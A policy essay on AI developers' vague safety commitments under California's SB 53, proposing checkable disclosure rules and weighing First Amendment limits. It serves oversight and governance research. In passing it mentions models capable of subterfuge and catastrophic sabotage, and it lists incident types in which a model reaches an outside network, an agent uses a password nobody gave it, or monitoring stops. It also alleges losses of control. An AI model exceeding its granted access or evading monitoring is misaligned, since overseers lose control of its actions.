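Some commitments are vague because companies don't know how to make them more precise. In early 2024, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for using undefined phrases such as a "substantial increase" in risk and "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone building a weapon. It also accepted that there was no established way to measure such risks. A numerical threshold set too early could become obsolete within months, and a company might then comply with it while ignoring a danger its own experts could see.

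Better tests have not solved this problem, partly because the models have also improved. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, cites Anthropic's admission that confidently ruling out some dangerous capabilities has become harder and can require more subjective judgments than the company would like. A company can easily show that a weak model can't help build a weapon, but this is much harder when the model answers most of the test questions correctly and the remaining doubt is whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

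Rapid change is a weaker excuse for vagueness, because a company can write a precise rule and revise it later, as SB 53 allows. But each revision invites accusations of backsliding, so a company that expects to revise often may prefer vague wording it never has to change.

Security is only a limited justification for vague commitments. A developer has good reason not to tell attackers exactly what its monitoring looks for, but it can write those details down and redact them from the public version. The attorney general can then compare the original with what the developer did, which isn't possible if the developer never wrote a precise rule.

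### What the grades suggest

If immature science were the main cause of vagueness, frameworks should be weakest on technical questions, such as how to measure a risk, and much better on ordinary management, such as who can stop a release. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, graded the twelve published frameworks in enough detail to test this.

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A criterion scored 0% if the framework didn't mention it, 25% for partial coverage, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% only for exemplary coverage. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher graded the first three areas, another graded governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team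 published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
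| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best practice on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on each criterion. It would reach only 39% for risk analysis, which supports the excuse that nobody yet knows how to do this well. It would reach 75% for governance, but the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most didn't mention a senior executive responsible for risk, even though a company can name the person who can stop a release without any new science.

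Companies also tend to use their vaguest language where a promise would cost them most. Clauses on pausing development, for example, often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. The cheap-talk model predicts this, because the interests of the company and the public conflict most when safety requires giving up revenue. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, which is harder to excuse on technical grounds. Their standards could all fall together without any company breaking a promise.

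The grades are limited evidence of companies' motives. A company that says nothing about its auditors may have excellent ones, and a small company may not have written a full policy yet. The graders deliberately marked down discretionary language, so the low totals partly reflect the same vagueness they might be used to explain. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third, though the graders disclosed this.

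### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The Federation of American Scientists called such promises costly signals, because a company that didn't mean them would be reluctant to make them. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

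Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". By this reasoning, Anthropic would lose customers and investors if it paused while rivals kept going, and the pause might do little for safety because someone else would build a similar model anyway. Gallagher notes that the critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

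Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said another reason was that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under a strict rule, an unwelcome test result has serious consequences for the company, so the people interpreting the test have a strong motive to find that the model passed. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, a tougher penalty for admitting danger increases the company's bias, which makes its reports less informative. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

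His argument is serious, but it supports more than one remedy. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and had an outside evaluator with no stake in the release interpret the test. Instead, it weakened the promise and kept most of the judgment inside the company.

The new policy is stricter in some other ways. According to Samadi, version 3.1 requires Anthropic to report every three to six months on the risks from all its public models and some internal ones, with approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If the case for a model depends on how little risk it adds to what already exists, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Version 3.2 gave the trust a bigger role in arranging outside reviews. Outsiders can check whether a report appeared on time much more easily than they could have checked whether Anthropic's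 safety procedures were keeping up.

Only part of Anthropic's policy became vaguer. The company replaced a promise about what it would do in an emergency with promises about what it would write down and who would sign it. The new promises are easier to enforce but protect the public less directly, since a company can publish a thorough report on a dangerous model and still release the model.

Some of the old safeguards remain as recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic can't breach. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) quotes Anthropic's policy on models with a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". For these models, Anthropic recommends an industry standard of making a strong argument that they won't carry out catastrophic sabotage.

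### A separate document for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, but Stelling and colleagues also graded the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

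| Subject | Voluntary policy | Framework for SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the most dangerous models | "Halt further development" until it has specified the necessary safeguards | Not deploy if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| OpenAI: second-highest cyber level | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | No misalignment safeguards attached to that level |
| Anthropic: safeguards not ready | Pause or delay, until February 2026 | Risk tiers without binding safeguards |

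In each row, the legally enforceable document requires less of the company. OpenAI also moved its legal duties to the new document less than four months after the Midas Project cited the old one in accusing OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to avoid another dispute, though it had already promised to clarify the old text.

Some of the wording has a more innocent explanation. According to Samadi, OpenAI wrote the new document for both the EU's AI Act and California's law, and it uses a more legal vocabulary. Lawyers trying to satisfy two governments with one text naturally use words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate". But that doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the more specific safeguards, which it could have included without breaking either law.

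SB 53 almost certainly caused the companies to write separate documents, since neither would have needed a compliance framework without it. The law also gave them a reason to put their more demanding promises elsewhere, because they can be fined for breaking a promise in the compliance framework but probably not for breaking the same promise in a voluntary policy.

Companies' commitments were vague before SB 53, so the law did not cause the vagueness. The Federation of American Scientists complained about undefined thresholds in early 2024, and SB 53 was introduced in January 2025. SaferAI graded versions of the Anthropic and OpenAI policies that were published months before Governor Newsom signed the bill. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework by August 2025, after releasing a model that exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.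 The bill was then still before the legislature, so xAI might have been anticipating it, but having exceeded its own thresholds was a more immediate reason to remove them.

The law also doesn't explain very well why Anthropic stopped promising to pause. The company made that change two months after it had put its legal duties in a separate document, and its staff attributed the change to competition and pressure on its tests. Companies do give convenient reasons, and Anthropic's lawyers may have had others in mind. But the law is unlikely to be the main cause, because it mostly left the voluntary policy alone.

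SaferAI kept its criteria fixed so it could grade later versions the same way. If it also graded the legal frameworks and compared companies above SB 53's revenue threshold with those below it, we would understand much better how far the law has changed what companies are willing to promise.

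## Disclosure rules that make safety claims checkable

Under SB 53, OpenAI has promised not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. Nobody outside the company can currently check that promise, but six additions would let outsiders do so.

### Rewriting one clause

The table applies the promise to one risk, a model that helps people make biological weapons. All the figures are invented for illustration.

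| Addition | New words in the clause | What an outsider can now ask | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named test | "Before release, 20 outside biologists will each spend 100 hours trying to get the model to answer 200 dangerous questions." | Did the test take place? | $400,000, at $200 an hour |
| Threshold | "The risk is unacceptable if they obtain complete answers to more than two questions." | Did the model pass? | The number is partly arbitrary and may age badly |
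| Deadline | "The test will end at least 14 days before release." | Did it end in time? | Up to two weeks of lost sales |
| Required action | "If the model fails, we will not release it until improved safeguards pass a new test with new questions." | Did the company release a model that had failed? | A longer delay, and pressure on the testers to find a pass |
| Responsible officer | "The chief safety officer will sign a statement that the test met these terms." | Who approved the release? | Cautious people may not want the job |
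| Record | "We will publish the date and result of every run within seven days and keep the logs for five years." | Are the other answers true? | Rivals and opposing lawyers learn more |

Each addition has little effect without the others. For example, a company that promises only to run the test keeps that promise even if the model fails and the company sells it anyway.

The word "every" in the last row matters because a company could otherwise repeat a test and report only the best result. Suppose the safeguards let through 3% of the test questions, so a typical run produces six complete answers. The model still has about a 6% chance of passing a single run by luck. If the company runs the test ten times with new questions, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 46%.

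A company with good safeguards can also miss the threshold by chance. A model that lets through only one question in 200 would still fail about 8% of the time. Using more questions would reduce both kinds of error but cost more.

Lawyers could still argue about what counts as a complete answer, so the company should say who grades the answers and how. They could also argue about the meaning of "release", since the clause doesn't cover use by the company's own staff, the issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But an outsider with the logs could settle most of these arguments.

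The outsider still couldn't tell whether two answers in 200 is safe. Stelling and colleagues want companies to first set the greatest probability and severity of harm they will accept, then derive their thresholds from that limit. They graded twelve frameworks, and all scored below 25% on defining it.

### Common measures

A company can follow this pattern and still choose an easy test. A law that prescribes a common measure makes that harder and lets readers compare companies.

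Greenhouse gas reporting offers some evidence that common measures work. California's SB 253 requires large companies to report emissions from sources they own or control (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2). In November 2026 a federal appeals court credited studies in which such mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

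Restaurant hygiene grades show the risk of trusting such results too quickly. In 1998, Los Angeles introduced letter grades for restaurants to display, and in 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20% afterwards. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with better data and found no effect. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway.

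Another weakness of AI tests as a common measure is that models can become too capable for them within months, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same from year to year. Instead of writing particular tests into law, legislators would do better to require each report to state the model version, the test, the number of attempts, the score, who ran the test and what access they had. A standards body could then replace tests as they go out of date.

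DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires documentation throughout the software's life and a traceable link from each requirement to the tests that verify it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that such requirements have helped innovation in aviation by reducing uncertainty about liability. A safety framework could likewise link each promise to evidence that the company kept it.

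But traceability shows only that software meets its requirements. The flight-control software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, largely did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was dangerous.

### Making an executive sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify, for each quarterly and annual report, that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

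The evidence that signatures work is mixed. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues later found that share prices barely reacted to whether a company's executives had sworn. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but more often changed how they ran the business to hit a profit target, for example by cutting research. That study can't separate the effect of the signatures from that of the rest of the act.

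The phrase "to their knowledge" also lets people deny that they knew a statement was false. Richard Scrushy ran HealthSouth, a hospital company that overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. His lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. Four years later, a judge in a shareholder lawsuit, which had a lower standard of proof, ordered him to pay $2.9 billion.

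A safety officer's signature would be stronger evidence if it covered facts the officer can check. It's hard to sign "this list includes every run of the test" falsely by accident, while "our safeguards are appropriate" is almost impossible to prove false. Executives who certify accounts often ask their subordinates to sign statements first, which may be the most useful effect of requiring certification. If safety officers did the same, an engineer who knew that a run was missing from the list would have to sign a false statement to hide it.

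### Gujarat's pollution auditors

A record is less credible if the company chooses who checks it. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where some factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year test of a different arrangement there.

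The experiment covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, as 3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations, reports. The researchers moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The 3ie report on the study describes four changes for the first group:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
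- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues found that the true figure was 59%. The auditors' readings were typically just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that let their clients pass.

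Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their character. Plants also cut their pollution in response, and the worst polluters cut the most. This result matters most for public safety because it shows that honest audits changed what the plants did as well as what people knew about them.

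The experiment introduced the four changes mostly together, so it can't show how well central payment would work on its own. A smokestack is also easier to audit than a safety framework. A second team can return to measure it a few days later, while a team checking an AI test would need the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and access. A law that required back-checks would therefore also have to require developers to preserve each version they test.

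Illinois requires an audit but lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. New York already collects money from large developers to fund its new office, and a similar fund could pay auditors. Assigning auditors at random would also make it harder for a company to replace inconvenient ones, as Vale allegedly did. But there are only a handful of developers and qualified auditors, so each auditor would soon be assigned to the same developer again. Banning auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit would reduce the temptation to please them.

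### Incidents that staff don't recognise

A developer can report only the failures that its staff notice and recognise. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared the harm that hospitals had done to Medicare patients with the hospitals' own incident reports. Staff had reported only about 14% of the events. Administrators said most of the rest went unreported because staff did not think the events were reportable.

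SB 53 risks the same problem because developers must judge whether an incident involved a catastrophic risk, and sometimes whether it caused an injury. A better list would name events that an engineer can recognise from a log: a model under test connects to an outside network, an agent uses a password nobody gave it, or monitoring stops for more than an hour. The attack on Hugging Face would have qualified under the first.

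Such a list would produce many reports of harmless events. A regulator could ask for immediate alerts only when a model reaches someone else's systems, and for monthly counts of all other events. An immediate alert would need a follow-up, as under the SEC's cyber-incident rule.

### Paying people to speak

Employees are among the best sources of evidence about corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

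Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. A reward might be necessary because employees who speak up can put their jobs at risk. In the same study, 82% of the employees whose names became public said the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

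SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation for whistleblowing but offers them no reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. If California paid 30% of the maximum fine for one violation, the employee would get $300,000. Many AI researchers earn more than that in a year, and they may own shares that would fall in value if they reported a violation. A reward for AI whistleblowers would therefore need a generous minimum, or to be a share of penalties much larger than SB 53's.

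Rewards can also tempt people to delay reporting a small problem until it grows and would earn them more money. The SEC reduces its awards for unreasonable delay, and a state could do the same. The state's program should also cover contractors, since the outside specialists who attack a model's safeguards often know best how weak those safeguards are.

### Notice before a promise gets weaker

SB 53 lets a developer publish a weaker framework up to 30 days after adopting it. The US Federal Power Act is stricter with utilities that sell wholesale power. A utility proposes its own prices and terms, files them with a federal regulator, and must then follow them. It normally has to give 60 days' notice before changing them, and the regulator can suspend the change for up to five months while it investigates.

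A similar rule would stop an AI developer from raising a danger threshold in the week its model reached it. Only the published framework would be valid. The 60-day delay should apply only to changes that weaken a framework, because nobody gains from delaying a better safeguard. A court could identify those changes by checking whether the new text permits anything the old text prohibited.

The electricity rule works partly because the regulator can reject an unreasonable price. Notice alone would give employees, customers and journalists two months to object, but their objections might not stop a determined company. The notice period would also hurt a developer that discovered a real flaw in its test. An exception for changes approved by an independent auditor would help such a developer, but it would give the auditor more power.

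### A safe harbour for bad news

Pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns.

A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days usually escapes the penalty if the FAA finds out about it some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent roughly two million reports. These reveal hazards that nobody would otherwise have written down, but they don't show how often mistakes happen, because people choose whether to report.

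SB 53's good-faith exemption protects an honest statement that turns out to be wrong, but a developer that discovers it skipped a test faces the same maximum fine whether it reports the lapse or stays silent. A safe harbour could reduce the fine for an accidental breach if the developer reported it within ten days and fixed the cause.

A safe harbour for developers would need to be narrower than the one for pilots, because a developer may gain millions from skipping a test, while a pilot gains nothing from flying at the wrong altitude. It should exclude deliberate and repeated breaches and never prevent victims from suing.

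Kierans and colleagues suggest a larger concession, based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. A federal body would certify AI developers' safety practices, and a cap on liability would encourage them to take part. The cap might well produce better documents, but it would also reduce what a developer could lose in a catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't reduce the harm to everyone else.

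### Gaming, secrets, scarce auditors and cost

Companies can cheat on a precise test more easily than on a vague one. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions in ordinary driving. An AI developer could likewise train its safeguards on 200 known questions and leave the rest of biology unprotected. An auditor should therefore keep some questions secret, change them often and track how people get round the safeguards after release.

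Secrecy makes the results harder for the public to check, and companies also have trade secrets to protect. xAI argues in its challenge to AB 2013, California's training data law, that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

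A company can usually publish a safety test's score and the number of runs while keeping the questions private. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one letter does. An auditor who later reads the questions can recompute the hash to confirm that the company did not rewrite the test after seeing the results.

The shortage of auditors is a better objection. Most people who can test a frontier model work for a developer or want to. But much of an audit doesn't require that expertise. An ordinary auditor can check whether the test ended 14 days before release, whether the company published every run, and whether the right officer signed. Specialists could focus on whether the test measured anything useful. Gujarat's experiment also greatly improved the work of auditors already in business.

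Fixed costs favour large companies. If tests and audits cost each developer $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.025%. Congress faced the same complaint about Sarbanes-Oxley, and in 2010 it permanently excused the smallest public companies from having an outside auditor attest to their internal controls. SB 53 already exempts smaller developers from having a framework. If a central fund paid the auditors, the state could charge each developer according to its revenue and extend the audits to smaller companies with very capable models.

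### What a state can make a company say

The First Amendment limits disclosure laws, because a law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, distinguish three tests that judges use:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates the content of speech. The state must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely succeeds.
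- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The most lenient test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* (1985). It allows the state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about a product or service if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome.

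Judges used to apply the lenient test to most factual disclosures by businesses. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made pregnancy centres tell women about state services, including abortion. It held that abortion was a controversial subject. Companies have since argued that many other compelled disclosures are controversial too.

X, the social media company, made such an argument against California's AB 587. The law required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and on what they did about such posts. A trial judge upheld the law under the lenient test. A unanimous Ninth Circuit panel reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), applying strict scrutiny because the reports would reveal a company's opinions on politically charged subjects. California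 settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

*Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a separate duty to post terms of service stayed in force because X had not appealed over it. Goldman, a law professor, thinks that duty has serious constitutional defects too, but the panel suggested that a state could require companies to disclose the moderation policies they already have.

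In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful content. Those assessments went to the attorney general in confidence, so a state can't avoid the First Amendment just by keeping the reports private.

#### The climate ruling

In the most important recent decision, on 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in a challenge by business groups to California's two climate-disclosure laws. The court divided the disclosures by what companies were required to do.

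Companies can count emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The majority treated reports of these emissions as commercial speech, writing that they "function like product warnings in capital markets". It applied intermediate scrutiny and let the reports go ahead. It took a different view of Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and others the company does not control. Reports of those emissions would rest largely on other people's data or on estimates, and the court thought they were too remotely connected to investors' decisions.

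SB 261 would have made companies report how climate change might affect their finances and what they were doing about it. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that these reports required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and value judgements about how a business should respond. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and found the whole law likely unconstitutional, partly because California could regulate emissions directly, which would restrict speech less.

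The decision was a preliminary one by a divided panel, and WilmerHale expected the parties to seek further review.

| California law | What companies must disclose | Where the courts stand |
|---|---|---|
| AB 587 | How they define and treat hate speech, disinformation and similar posts | Likely unconstitutional |
| Age-Appropriate Design Code | Risks to children from harmful content, and plans to reduce them | Likely unconstitutional |
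| SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 | Emissions from their own operations and purchased energy | Likely constitutional |
| SB 253, Scope 3 | Emissions by suppliers, customers and others | Likely unconstitutional |
| SB 261 | Climate-related financial risks, and their response | Likely unconstitutional |
| AB 2013 | Summary of the data used to train an AI model | In force; appeal pending |

#### The first AI case

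xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013 will probably be the Ninth Circuit's first ruling on an AI transparency law. The law lists twelve subjects, including the sources of the training data and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare models on the market. But he applied intermediate scrutiny, not the lenient test, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

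The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and that the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act violates the First Amendment. If a developer challenged SB 53 on those grounds, California would have the strongest case for the required report on each new model, because that report, like a report of Scope 1 emissions, consists mostly of facts about the company's own operations.

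The framework itself is more exposed to a legal challenge, though neither the developer nor California could be confident of winning. The *X Corp.* panel thought a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, and a description of existing procedures is similar. But a developer must also explain how it decides that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and it could argue that this resembles the predictions in SB 261. California could reply that the framework concerns the physical danger of the developer's own product, which is further from politics than hate speech or climate strategy.

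The duty to comply with a framework regulates conduct, so a free-speech challenge to it would be weaker than one to the duty to write and publish the framework. But if a court struck down that second duty, the developer might have nothing to comply with. California could then require particular tests directly, as the climate ruling suggests it could do for emissions, and developers might like that even less.

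The state would also need evidence of misleading claims. In the climate case, it argued that its laws would prevent such claims, but the court said the record did not show that companies routinely made them. California is better prepared on AI, because it alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state far more losses of control than the public had heard about.

#### Do facts survive better than opinions?

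So far they have, at least in the Ninth Circuit, but courts can still block a requirement to disclose facts. The requirement to report Scope 3 emissions failed because those emissions were other people's. Courts have also blocked required warnings that acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, may cause cancer, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and how the company developed it, rather than make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. A company states a fact when it reports that the biologists obtained complete answers to seven of 200 questions, even if scientists disagree about how dangerous those answers are, but it gives an opinion when it calls the model's remaining risk acceptable. The rewritten clause could drop the word "unacceptable"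 and state only that the company won't release a model if the biologists obtain three or more complete answers from it.

Legislators also need to plan for a court striking down part of a law. The Ninth Circuit sent SB 253 back to the trial judge to decide whether the Scope 3 rule can be separated from the rest. If it can't, the judge may also block the reporting requirements that the Ninth Circuit found likely constitutional. An AI disclosure law could reduce that risk by putting the requirement to disclose test results in its own section and stating that this section remains in force if a court strikes down the others.
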